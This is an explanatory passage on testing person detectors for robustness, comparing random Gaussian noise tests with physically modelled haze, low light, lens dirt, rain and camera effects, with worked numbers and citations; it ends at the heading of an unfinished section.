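# Testing a detector with the conditions of its deployment or with random noise

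## What are the two kinds of test, and what is each meant to show?

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that marks where objects of given kinds appear in a camera image. Cars, drones, ships and security cameras use detectors to find people, vehicles and vessels. Developers mostly measure a new detector on photographs taken in decent light and clear air. The detector is then used in fog, at dusk or behind a wet lens, where it can perform quite differently.

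Robustness testing is an attempt to find out, before a detector is deployed, how much its performance will change in use. The tester takes correctly labeled images, changes them in a controlled way, and runs the detector again. Each change is called a perturbation, and its strength is how heavily the tester applies it.

A generic noise test adds random changes to the pixels, using the same method whatever the detector is for. In a context-specific test, the tester identifies the physical conditions the camera will operate in, models them, and applies the models to the images. Both tests produce a score for each strength of perturbation, so they are easy to confuse, but they support different claims.

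One example is a driverless vehicle that works outdoors, on a farm or a building site, with a forward-facing camera and a detector used only to find people in its path. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor et al., 2018) also uses person detection as its safety-critical example. It is a good choice because a person the detector misses may die, while a false alarm only stops the vehicle unnecessarily.

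### What the detector puts out, and how to score it

For each image, the detector returns a list of detections. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) represents a detection as a class (here "person") and an area, usually a rectangle given by its upper-left corner, width and height. In practice, detectors also give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score mainly ranks detections. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of a person only if someone has checked that about 90% of detections with that score are correct.

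The vehicle cannot brake for every low-confidence detection, so its engineers set a confidence threshold and the system ignores anything below it. In an invented example, a test set of 200 images shows 100 people. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector finds 60 of them and raises 3 false alarms. At 0.3, it finds 90 and raises 60 false alarms. Recall, the share of people found, rises from 60% to 90%, while precision, the share of detections that are correct, falls from about 95% to 60%. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more pointless stops, and studying the neural network won't show how many of those stops a farmer will tolerate before switching the system off.

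The same trade-off shows how much a drop in confidence matters for a single person. *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), a blog post that presents the paper by Pezzementi and colleagues, shows example images with the strength of each detection and the average number of false alarms per image that would result from setting the threshold at that strength. In the invented numbers above, a man scores 0.8 in clear air and 0.3 in haze. To detect him in haze, the engineers must accept 60 false alarms in 200 images instead of 3.

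A mark counts as right if its box fits the labelled box closely enough. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far left, the shared area is 4,000 pixels and the total area is 6,000, so the IoU is two thirds. A scorer who requires an IoU of 50% accepts this mark, but one who requires 75% rejects it and counts both a false alarm and a missed person.

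Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a confidence threshold. The scorer lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, so it equals AP for a detector with one class. Conventions differ on how closely a predicted box must fit the true one. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, scored one of their three datasets at 50% IoU and averaged over requirements from 50% to 95% for the other two, so scores from the first can't be compared with scores from the others. mAP also has a limitation for the farm vehicle, which runs at one confidence threshold, because it combines results from all thresholds, including many at which nobody would let the vehicle drive.

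### Where the detector has to work

A detector's deployment domain is the set of places, weather, light, sensors and objects it has to handle. In driving, engineers call this the operational design domain, or ODD. For the farm vehicle, the domain might include dust, low sun, morning mist, a dirty lens and people crouching between rows of vines, and it might well exclude snow.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it receives in use. If all the training images were taken in a dry summer, using the model on images taken in October involves a distribution shift. *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, from the documentation of the robustness-testing toolkit NRTK, uses the term for both natural variation and artificial perturbation.

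*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) defines a shift more narrowly. It treats an image as the product of a chain that runs from the environment through the sensor to later processing such as compression, and it counts only a change in that chain as a shift. Moving a street-sign reader to a country with other signs and another language is therefore a shift, while a freak snowstorm in the old country is a rare draw from the same distribution. The wide sense is good enough for most purposes, but the narrower one is useful when designing tests, because even a perfectly representative test set will contain few if any examples of a rare condition. A tester who wants to learn about that condition has to include it more often than it would naturally occur.

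### The generic noise test

The standard recipe fits on a line:

*x′* = clip(*x* + *n*, 0, 1), with each *n*ᵢ drawn independently from N(0, σ²)

Here *x* is the image, with brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The noise *n* is an array of the same size, with one random number per pixel, or three in a colour image, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

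σ alone sets the strength of the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, included this kind of noise in a standard benchmark for image classifiers, which give a whole image one label and mark no positions. The software library YAMLE has an adapted copy of their code, which sets σ to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for its five levels on all but very small images. At the first level, about two thirds of the values in a mid-grey patch change by less than 0.08, which looks like film grain. At the fifth, clipping sets nearly one in five values in the same patch to black or full brightness.

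The noise formula has no terms for distance, light sources or people. The noise at each pixel is drawn independently from the same distribution, whether the pixel shows a man thirty metres away or the vehicle's own bumper.

A random-noise test can directly show how much a detector depends on fine pixel detail that grain destroys. The noise is not wholly artificial, since Gaussian noise can appear in low light, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. The test takes little effort to run and repeat, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about how the detector will be used.

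People often hope that a test with random noise will also show how a detector handles weather. This assumes that robustness is one general quality, so that a detector that tolerates arbitrary damage will tolerate weather too. Michaelis and colleagues argue that, ideally, a model robust to every possible corruption should have no trouble with a change in the weather. But they add that nobody can test every possible corruption, and they propose a diverse set as an approximation. A test with Gaussian noise alone covers only a very small part of that set.

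### The context-specific test

Here the tester replaces *n* with a model of a physical condition. The perturbed image becomes *x′* = *g*(*x*, *s*), where *g* is the model and *s* is the condition's strength, ideally in units that can be measured outdoors, such as visibility in metres.

*g* often requires more than the picture. Haze takes more light from far objects than from near ones, so a faithful simulation requires the distance to everything in the scene. Pezzementi and colleagues simulated haze and defocus using stereo images, which are taken by two cameras side by side whose slightly different views reveal distance. They call perturbations that use such scene information "contextual". "Context-specific" is a little wider. It also includes a smear on the lens, which doesn't require a distance map but is as much a part of the farm vehicle's normal working conditions as mist.

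The method needs little labelling because adding haze to an image does not change where people are in it. If an annotator has drawn a box around a woman at the gate in the clear image, the box is still right in the hazy version. One labelled image therefore yields test images at as many haze strengths as the tester likes, and the clear original serves as a control because it differs only in the haze. In thick enough haze, however, no trace of the woman is left in the pixels, and scoring against the label still requires a detection that no camera image could support.

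Testing a detector with the conditions of its deployment is meant to show which conditions, at what strength, make it unfit for its job. Pettersen and Zhu want to know when an autonomous vehicle should stop relying on its detector, so they increase simulated fog, rain, snow or lighting until the detector's output no longer matches its output on the normal image. NRTK's documentation advises testers to keep the strengths within realistic operating bounds and to present their findings as "indicative of potential sensitivity", not as proof that the system will fail in operation. That caution seems right, because simulated haze only approximates real haze. A failure in simulated haze is a good reason to collect real hazy images.

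### Attacks and field tests

Neither test is an adversarial attack, in which somebody searches for a change that makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two ideas side by side for a classifier *f*, an image *x* and its true label *y*:

- corruption robustness: the average, over a set of corruptions *c*, of P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*)
- adversarial robustness: the minimum, over all changes δ smaller than a budget *b*, of P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*)

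The first test measures a model's average performance on damage chosen without regard to the model. The second, an attack, measures its worst-case performance on small damage tailored to it. An attack is the right test if someone might try to fool the farmer's detector. It is a poor guide to performance in fog because, as Pettersen and Zhu object, adversarial examples typically do not represent bad weather or light. An attack also limits the size of the damage. Drenkow and colleagues note that ordinary corruptions often exceed this limit, so a model that is safe within it may have no protection against them.

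Field testing means driving the vehicle, or at least its camera, through real weather. NRTK's documentation calls diverse real-world data covering the full range of deployment conditions the gold standard, but hardly anyone has such data because collecting them is extremely expensive and sometimes impossible. Images of people also raise privacy concerns, which is why *Towards Robustness of Person Search Against Corruptions*, a study of systems that find a particular person in a scene, builds its benchmarks from existing public images. Real weather is also hard to use in a controlled experiment. A foggy morning and a clear afternoon have different people in different places, so a lower score in the fog may be due to the fog or to the people. Still, field testing is the only one of these tests that uses actual fog, so simulation results ultimately have to be checked against it.

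### The common corruptions, a mixed case

ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, is hard to classify as either kind of test. It consists of 15 synthetic perturbations, usually called common corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

| Group | Corruptions | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
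| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus; a frosted window; a fast-moving camera; a fast approach to the object |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | falling snow; ice on a lens or window; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting and object colour; local stretching; enlargement of a small image; lossy compression |

Michaelis and colleagues used the same 15 corruptions to test detectors, so a developer can run the farm vehicle's detector through them in an afternoon and report a result for "fog". But this fog is a random cloud pattern from the diamond-square algorithm, a computer-graphics method for drawing natural-looking terrain. YAMLE's copy of the code adds the pattern to the image and rescales the brightness without accounting for distance, so severity 3 doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres.

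The list is also the same for everyone. It includes snow, which the farm vehicle may never encounter, but omits dust and rain, which the vehicle will encounter. A separate set for tuning models includes "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens. Drenkow and colleagues add that the usual summary scores weight all types and severities equally, although in nature they differ widely in frequency and consequences.

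Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the list of corruptions in advance so that researchers could not change the test or pick flattering results, which is a real advantage when comparing models. But it also means that the weather group is a generic test, despite the weather names.

Most of the research up to 2021 used generic tests, and most of it concerned classifiers. Of the 53 studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, 38 dealt with classification and four with object detection. They counted 25 that concentrated on sensor effects such as noise and blur, and nine on environmental effects such as lighting and rain.

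A context-specific test may find failures that random noise misses, or it may only take more work to reach the same verdict. If it does find more, testers need to know which conditions to model, how strongly to apply them and how to score the outcome. The most awkward question is whether the result reflects real conditions or only the tester's assumptions about them, since someone has to decide what haze looks like and how much of it the vehicle will meet.

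## How are haze, darkness and a dirty lens put into a test image?

Haze changes a photograph in two ways. When a woman stands at the far end of a row of vines, droplets in the air scatter away some of the light travelling from her to the camera. The same droplets scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a pale veil over what is left of her. Ding (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters From a Sequence of Stereo Images*, gives the usual model, which adds the two effects together at every pixel:

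observed pixel = *t* × scene pixel + (1 − *t*) × haze colour

The transmission *t* is the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera unscattered. The haze colour is the colour the camera would record through infinitely deep haze, usually a light grey.

Suppose each metre of haze removes 1.5% of the light that enters it. Then 98.5% is left after one metre, 97% after two and about 22% after a hundred. With ever thinner slices in place of whole metres, this becomes

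*t* = exp(−β × distance)

where β, the attenuation coefficient, is the thickness of the haze. In this example it is 0.015 per metre.

Contrast shrinks by the same factor. If a man's jacket and the hedge beside him, both 100 m away, differ in brightness by 0.3 in clear air, they differ by only 0.3 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07 in this haze. The veil adds the same brightness to both, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

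### From visibility to haze

People on a farm talk about visibility in metres rather than measuring β, but one can be converted to the other. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) defines visibility *V* as the greatest distance at which *t* is at least 5%. Setting exp(−β*V*) to 0.05 gives β*V* = 2.996, so β is about 3.0/*V*.

Other people use a stricter threshold. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, use β = 3.912/*V*, which corresponds to a transmission of 2% at the limit of visibility. Their software tests SLAM systems, which work out where a moving camera is while building a map of its surroundings. These are not detectors, but they have to cope with the same fog. For a visibility of 200 m, the two definitions give different pictures:

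| Distance | *t* if visibility means 5% | *t* if visibility means 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 50 m | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 100 m | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 200 m | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Fog with a visibility of 200 m in Hefny and colleagues' software is therefore as thick as fog with a visibility of about 153 m under the 5% definition. A tester who reports that a detector failed at 200 m also needs to give the definition of visibility they used.

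Sakaridis and colleagues used their version to build Foggy Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs with simulated fog. The fog comes in five thicknesses, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. All five count as fog, which is defined as visibility below 1 km. But when visibility is 600 m, 88% of the light from a pedestrian 25 m away still reaches the camera.

### Where the distances come from

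Software can calculate the distance for each pixel from a stereo pair. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so the software matches points between the pictures and converts each shift into a distance.

Distance estimates from two cameras get less accurate for objects farther away. If the cameras are 30 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 100 m away shifts by 3 pixels between the pictures. If the software finds a shift of 2 pixels instead, it puts the point at 150 m. At a visibility of 200 m, this one-pixel error lowers the transmission from 0.22 to 0.11, which halves the light from that object.

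Matching also fails completely in some places, such as blank walls or surfaces that only one camera can see. Sakaridis and colleagues found large holes and severe errors in the distances that came with their street photographs, so they repaired the distances first. They discarded any distance whose matched pixels differed too much in colour between the two pictures. Then they divided the picture into roughly 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough valid distances. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Finally, they used a filter to smooth the transmission without blurring it across the edges of objects.

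They also tested whether the repair helped, using a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel and draws no boxes. The model scored 37.8% on real foggy photographs after training on their simulated fog, and 36.2% after training on a cruder version that filled each hole with the nearest valid distance and skipped the final filter. The gain is small and concerns training, so it is only weak evidence about how much the repair matters in a test.

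Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, measures distance more directly, but it gives scattered points and the tester has to fill in the gaps between them. As a last resort, a neural network can estimate distance from a single picture. Hefny and colleagues' software uses recorded distances if the data set has them, computes them from stereo pairs if it can, and otherwise estimates them from single images.

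Distance estimates from a single image often get the overall scale wrong, because a small object nearby can look like a large one far away. In the haze equation, only the product of β and distance matters, so if every distance is 20% too long, the image shows haze 20% thicker than the tester intended. The haze still looks natural, but the visibility on the label is wrong. Errors in *relative* distance are worse, because they put a far object's haze on a near person.

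### One haze level for the whole picture

*t* has to vary with distance. When the visibility is 200 m, *t* = 0.47 is right for objects 50 m away, but a person at 20 m should keep 74% of her light and one at 100 m should keep 22%. Using 0.47 everywhere would put too much haze on the nearer person and far too little on the farther one, so the test would be easier on the small, distant people the detector was most likely to miss.

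Using a single haze level for the whole image also gets the background wrong. It can only reduce contrast, while real haze can make a near person easier to see. Suppose a man in a dark jacket (brightness 0.20) stands 25 m away, and the dark trees behind him (brightness 0.25) are 150 m away. The haze colour is 0.80 and the visibility is again 200 m. Haze lifts the jacket to 0.39 and the trees to 0.74, so the difference between them grows from 0.05 to 0.35 and the man stands out as a dark shape against a pale background. With *t* = 0.47 everywhere, the difference would instead shrink to 0.02.

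*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) makes a similar objection to the common corruptions, which apply the same motion blur to the whole image regardless of distance. Its remedy is also to account for distance, so that objects further from a moving camera blur less and poor focus affects only part of the scene.

Focus is worth working out because people often treat it as a plain blur. For a simple lens focused at distance *s*, a point at distance *d* spreads into a disc on the sensor with diameter

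*A* × *f*/(*s* − *f*) × |*d* − *s*|/*d*

where *A* is the width of the lens opening and *f* is the focal length. Suppose a knock has left the farm vehicle's camera focused at 1 m. Its lens has a focal length of 8 mm and an opening of 4 mm, and its pixels are 3 thousandths of a millimetre wide. A person at 20 m then blurs over about 10 pixels, and a person at 2 m over about 5.

### How three simulators handle haze

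*Putting image manipulations in context* (2018) uses stereo data to simulate haze and defocus, and members of the same group already had suitable video. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) had published labelled stereo video of people in orange and apple orchards, filmed from a tractor and a pickup truck. The benchmark has 76,000 labelled images of people. The 2018 paper also reports that distance information isn't always necessary, because simpler perturbations could predict the results of the stereo-based ones "in some cases".

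Sakaridis and colleagues were more selective about the photographs they used for Foggy Cityscapes. Most of the original street scenes were sunny, and simulated fog doesn't look much like real fog over hard shadows and strong contrast. For their high-quality set, they therefore kept only overcast scenes. They also required the pixel that set the haze colour to be sky, since their automatic method sometimes chose something else. Only 550 of 3,475 finely labelled photographs passed both checks. They made another 20,000 foggy images without these checks, because they preferred quantity for training.

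The main setting of the haze module in NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, is a number called "factor", which can be zero or higher. The tester may also supply a distance map, with values from 0 to 1, and a sky colour. Without a distance map, the module treats everything as equally far away, and without a sky colour it uses the average colour of the image. NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, a worked example in code, states that with neither input, the output is effectively a lower-contrast version of the original.

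If the haze colour equals the image's average *m*, the new average is *tm* + (1 − *t*)*m* = *m*. A picture of a dark orchard therefore stays as dark on average however thick the simulated haze is, while real daytime haze would make it paler.

The same example shows an easy improvement. It takes the sky colour from the photograph and uses a made-up distance map that runs from 1.0 at the top of the picture to 0.2 at the bottom. The map is a reasonable guess for flat ground seen from above, as in the example's drone photograph. It would work badly for the farm vehicle, where a man standing close to the camera fills most of the picture's height, so he would have thick haze around his head and thin haze around his boots.

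A tester can easily lose track of these settings, as an earlier version of NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* shows. It runs a detector on one photograph at 30 haze strengths and attributes the fact that objects near the bottom stay detected in thicker haze to the approximate distance map. But the code for that run sets only the factor, not a distance map, so by the module's defaults the haze should be the same everywhere. A likelier reason is that nearer objects are bigger in the image, since the commentary also reports that detection held up much better for medium-sized objects than for small ones.

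NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* recommends the module for early screening and states that it does not model full atmospheric physics or differences between wavelengths. The stereo-based methods use the standard equation, which treats haze as equally thick everywhere, though Hefny and colleagues can vary β across the picture with a random pattern. The equation also leaves out light that scatters several times on its way to the camera, which gives a lamp in fog its glow.

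### Low light

Darkness is a deployment condition that itself brings random noise into an image, because photons arrive at the camera sensor at random. Each photon the sensor registers frees an electron, and the number of electrons at each pixel becomes that pixel's brightness. Two equally lit pixels rarely collect the same number. If a pixel collects λ electrons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √λ. This variation is called shot noise, and better electronics cannot remove it.

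The electronics add read noise, a small random error each time the camera reads out a pixel. This error is roughly normally distributed and doesn't depend on the amount of light. Finally, the camera multiplies the result by a gain to make the dark picture bright enough to use, which also multiplies the noise.

To turn a daylight picture *x* into a dark one, a tester can follow these steps in order:

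electrons = Poisson(*k* × *F* × *x*) + N(0, *r*²)

*x′* = clip(*g* × electrons, 0, 1), with *g* = 1/(*k* × *F*)

*F* is the number of electrons a fully bright pixel collects in daylight, *k* is the fraction of daylight remaining, *r* is the read noise and *g* is the gain. The table below uses invented but plausible values of 10,000 electrons for *F* and 3 electrons for *r*, and a mid-grey pixel with brightness 0.5.

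| Light left | Electrons, on average | Noise in electrons | Signal divided by noise | Noise in the final picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 5,000 | 71 | 71 | 0.007 |
| 1/100 | 50 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 0.077 |
| 1/1,000 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.37 |

The last two values are close to 0.08 and 0.38, the weakest and strongest settings of the standard Gaussian noise test. That test comes close to simulating low light for a mid-grey wall, but not for a person, because shot noise depends on the signal. At a hundredth of daylight, a dark coat with brightness 0.05 has noise of 0.037 and a white shirt with brightness 0.9 has noise of 0.10. Gaussian noise of 0.077 across the whole image is twice as strong as it should be on the coat and about a quarter too weak on the shirt.

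The formulas for low light and haze work on amounts of light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a curve that uses more of its available values for dark tones. The tester has to undo the curve, apply the formula and then restore the curve. Skipping these conversions makes the haze look thinner than it should. For example, in haze with *t* = 0.47 and a haze colour stored as 0.80, a dark jacket stored as 0.20 comes out at 0.61 with the conversions (using the common approximation of a power of 2.2) and at 0.52 without them.

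Real cameras can also respond to the dark by keeping the shutter open for longer, opening the lens wider or raising the gain, so a tester who only adds noise is simulating a camera with fixed settings. Drenkow (2026), in *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, points out that a badly exposed image may therefore combine noise with low contrast and a shallow range of sharp focus. A longer exposure also causes motion blur. If the farm vehicle's camera keeps its shutter open for a twentieth of a second, a person walking across its path at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm. At a distance of 10 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is a smear of 7 or 8 pixels.

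Even a careful version of this method darkens a daytime scene, so the shadows still come from the sun and there are no lit headlamps or windows. For a detector that works under street lights, these differences could matter as much as the noise.

### Dirt, droplets, rain and glare

Dirt on the lens is simpler, because it stays in the same place in every picture, whatever is behind it. Hefny and colleagues draw it as dark spots with soft edges, since anything so close to the lens is badly out of focus. The tester sets the spots' size, colour and opacity, and the pattern stays fixed across video frames.

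A water droplet on the lens bends light as well as blocking it, so it acts as a tiny extra lens and shows a distorted view of the scene. NRTK's *Environment Perturbers* lists settings for the number and size of drops and the strength of the blur. Two more settings, *n_air* and *n_water*, are evidently the refractive indices that determine how sharply light bends when it enters the water.

Simulating falling rain also depends on distance from the camera. Distant drops are too small to see individually and together act like thin fog, while near ones leave streaks. Hefny and colleagues first add a fog-like layer for the distant drops. A particle simulator then calculates where the visible drops would fall in the camera's view, and the software draws each one using a streak from an existing database and matches its brightness to the surroundings. The tester sets the rainfall in millimetres per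 hour. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, 2024) describes earlier work on the same principle, with layers of rain and fog placed by distance.

Pettersen and Zhu mention that rain also causes reflections on the road surface. Neither streaks nor drops on the lens reproduce these, so a detector that mistakes a pedestrian's reflection for a real pedestrian could pass both tests.

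Unlike haze, darkness or a dirty lens, glare adds light without taking away any of the scene's own. Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and spreads a veil and bright spots across the picture, which can make parts of it brighter than the sensor can record. NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* lists a lens flare effect for simulating this, next to NRTK's brightness changes. A simulated flare can look convincing but be in an impossible place if the shadows in the photograph show that the sun was behind the camera.

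### Models of the camera itself

For a drone or an aircraft, the camera and its height can matter more than the weather. The width of ground that one pixel covers is the pixel's width times the height, divided by the focal length. With pixels 4 thousandths of a millimetre wide and a 50 mm lens, each pixel covers 8 cm of ground from a height of 1 km and 24 cm from 3 km, so a person half a metre across is about six pixels wide in the first image and two in the second.

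pyBSM is a software model of an imaging system that calculates such effects from a description of the camera. NRTK uses it for several perturbations, including defocus. The central quantity is the optical transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives for patterns of each fineness. Broad shapes pass through a lens almost unharmed, while fine stripes fade to grey. Defocus, vibration and turbulent air each have a transfer function of their own, and multiplying these together gives the blur of the whole system.

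NRTK's documentation emphasizes sensor properties that a buyer can choose, such as focal length and the width of the lens opening. An engineer can therefore take pictures from one camera and test how a detector would perform with a cheaper one. The method can only simulate a worse camera, because no model can restore detail that the original camera failed to record.

### What a good simulation needs

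Hefny and colleagues set three requirements for simulated conditions. The strength of each effect should be in physical units where possible, the effect should depend on distance if the real one does, and the tester should be able to combine effects.

Physical units let somebody compare a test with a weather record or a data sheet. For motion blur, for example, the software takes the camera's speed and exposure time instead of a blur level from 1 to 5. At 50 km/h and 50 milliseconds, the camera moves 69 cm while the shutter is open, and the software calculates how far to smear each pixel based on its distance. It assumes that the camera moves straight ahead and that nothing else in the scene moves. That is fine for locating a vehicle among buildings, but for a person detector it leaves out the person's own movement.

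Their own software doesn't meet the requirement everywhere. It defines the strength of lens dirt as a number of particles, from 15 to 150, and measures particle size in pixels. Eighty particles therefore hide a smaller share of a high-resolution picture than of a low-resolution one, and nobody can compare a real muddy lens with the scale. The share of the lens covered by dirt would be easier to check.

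The reason to combine effects is that two mild problems may add up to a serious one, which separate tests would miss. At the strongest settings, the positioning error of one SLAM system, S3PO-GS, rose by 23% with rain and by 33% with a dirty lens, but by 243% with both. This result comes from only 200 frames of one drive, and S3PO-GS isn't a detector. Combining effects also doesn't always make the problem much worse. In the indoor tests, a cracked and dirty lens was about as bad as a cracked one for two of the three systems.

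### Why the order matters

To combine effects correctly, the tester has to apply them in the order they occur in a real camera image. Light passes through haze and rain, then through anything on the lens, then through the lens itself. The sensor then measures the light and adds noise, and compression comes last.

Adding the noise before the haze makes the test too easy. The jacket and the hedge 100 m away differ by 0.3 in clear air, and the sensor noise is 0.08. In the right order, haze cuts the difference to 0.07 before the sensor adds its noise, so the noise is larger than the difference. In the wrong order, the haze formula multiplies both the difference and the noise by 0.22. The difference is again 0.07, but the noise falls to 0.018, so the jacket stands out from the noise as well as it did in clear air. The most distant people would also have the least noise, a pattern no camera produces.

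Blur causes the same problem if the tester applies it after adding noise, because averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts independent noise to a third. Shrinking an image has a similar effect, and many detectors shrink images before processing them.

The software will run the effects in any order, so it is easy to put them in the wrong one. A sample configuration from Hefny and colleagues lists lens dirt first and rain second. If the software applies them in that order, it draws rain on top of the mud, although real rain falls in front of the lens and the mud would hide it. This hardly matters with a few small spots, but with a large smear, rain streaks would appear where the mud should block the view.

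Simulating fog at night requires applying darkness and fog in the right order and also varying the haze colour across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues warn that a constant haze colour is generally valid only by day. At night, fog is bright around lamps and nearly black elsewhere. A tester who darkens a street image and then adds the daytime haze colour gets bright white fog across the whole scene.

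### Editing images with generative models

Some conditions, most obviously night, are hard to write as formulas. Hefny and colleagues create night images with CycleGAN-Turbo, a neural network trained to turn one type of image into another. Such a network learns what night looks like from photographs, so it can in principle produce lit lamps, dark skies and shiny roads without anyone describing them. NRTK now also has an optional add-on for diffusion models, which create or edit images by removing noise in many small steps.

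Generating a night image with a neural network gives the tester less control than adding haze with a formula. With the formula, the tester knows the visibility in metres and knows that nothing else in the picture has changed. The generated night has no measured light level, and the network may also have changed textures, colours and small objects. If the detector then misses someone, the cause may be the darkness or some oddity of the edited image. Hefny and colleagues also warn that video can flicker, because the network edits each frame separately.

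The greatest risk for a detector test is that the labels become wrong, because the method depends on a box around a person staying correct after the image is changed. According to Hefny and colleagues, their network "largely preserves spatial layout", which may be enough for tracking a camera. But a person 80 m away may be only a dozen pixels wide, and the network could blur her into a hedge or turn a post into a man without changing the layout. The detector's score would then drop for missing a person who is no longer in the image or for detecting one the network added.

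People have to check at least a sample of the edited images by eye. A second detector would be quicker, but keeping only the images in which it still finds everyone would also remove those in which a person is present but hard to see, which are the images the test is for.

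## Why can a detector withstand random noise and still fail in haze?

Averaging neighbouring pixels removes most random noise but does nothing against haze. Suppose a man 100 m from the farm vehicle covers 400 pixels, and his jacket is darker than the hedge behind him by 0.20.

The tester first adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10. A single pixel of the jacket is now unreliable, because its error is typically half the difference of 0.20 between jacket and hedge. But the errors are independent, so they mostly cancel in an average over all 400 pixels. The uncertainty of that average is 0.10/√400 = 0.005, which is 1/40 of the difference.

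Now the tester adds haze to the clean picture, with a visibility of 200 m (under the 5% definition). At 100 m, 22% of the man's light gets through, so the difference between jacket and hedge shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.045. Averaging over 400 pixels gives a precise measurement of 0.045 but can't restore the original 0.20. The camera's own noise also matters more. If it is 0.02 per pixel, the contrast falls from 10 times the noise in clear air to about 2.2 times in haze.

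Stretching the contrast by a factor of 4.5 would restore it to 0.20, but would also raise the camera noise from 0.02 to 0.09. The result would be almost exactly the picture from the noise test. At this distance, then, the hazy picture holds about as much information about the man as the noisy one does, but someone, or some part of the network, has to stretch its contrast.

At other distances the two pictures are not equal. The table gives the man's contrast divided by the uncertainty of his average brightness, assuming the brightness of the hedge is known. The noise column leaves out the camera's own noise, which is small compared with the added noise.

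| Distance | Pixels on the man | Noise with σ = 0.10 | Haze, visibility 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1,600 | 80 | 189 |
| 100 m | 400 | 40 | 45 |
| 200 m | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Under random noise, the man gets harder to detect with distance only because he covers fewer pixels. Haze also lowers his contrast as distance grows, so this haze is a milder test than the noise at 50 m but a much harsher one at 200 m, and no single noise level σ matches it at every distance.

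Suppose a crude detector reports a person whenever the average brightness of a patch differs from that of its surroundings by more than 0.10. In the noisy picture, it measures a difference of 0.20, give or take 0.005, and finds the man almost every time, but in the hazy one it measures 0.045 and never finds him. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would let it find him in haze, but it would then report every faint shadow in clear air.

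A real detector has millions of learned weights and may well cope with weak contrast if its training pictures required it to. The arithmetic shows what information survives in the picture, but not how a trained network uses it. We need experiments to learn that, and most of the relevant ones used image classifiers.

### Coarse and fine patterns

The best-known explanation of these experiments relies on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of patterns of smooth light and dark stripes, each with its own width, direction and strength. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of stripes that fit across the picture. Broad stripes have low frequencies and represent gradual changes, such as a pale sky above dark ground, while fine stripes have high frequencies and represent leaves, sharp edges and the weave of a jacket. A calculation called the Fourier transform gives the strength of each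 pattern in a picture.

Gaussian noise has the same strength, on average, at every frequency. Since there are far more fine patterns than coarse ones, most of the noise's energy is in fine patterns. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, the nine coarsest of the 1,024 frequency components receive less than 1% of the energy. This is why the errors cancel in the worked example, since averaging over a patch keeps coarse patterns and discards fine ones.

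For haze, the standard haze equation gives the change at each pixel:

hazy − clear = (1 − *t*) × (haze colour − clear)

If haze is equally thick everywhere, the change it makes to a picture is a uniform tint minus a faded copy of the picture. The change therefore has the same mix of frequencies as the picture. Photographs have most of their strength in coarse patterns, so most of the change is coarse too. Lowering a picture's contrast also produces a mostly coarse change, for the same reason.

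Haze is called a "low-frequency" change because most of the change lies at low frequencies, but fine detail fades too. Uniform haze multiplies every pattern by the same *t*, so the weave of the jacket fades as much as the man's outline.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used these differences to explain some puzzling results with classifiers. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, but also with the larger photographs of ImageNet. They applied the common corruptions to the pictures, subtracted the originals and measured the frequencies of what remained. The noise had a large share of high frequencies compared with natural pictures, while fog and contrast changes were mostly low-frequency. Many kinds of blur were also high-frequency changes, because blur removes fine detail.

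### What training with noise does

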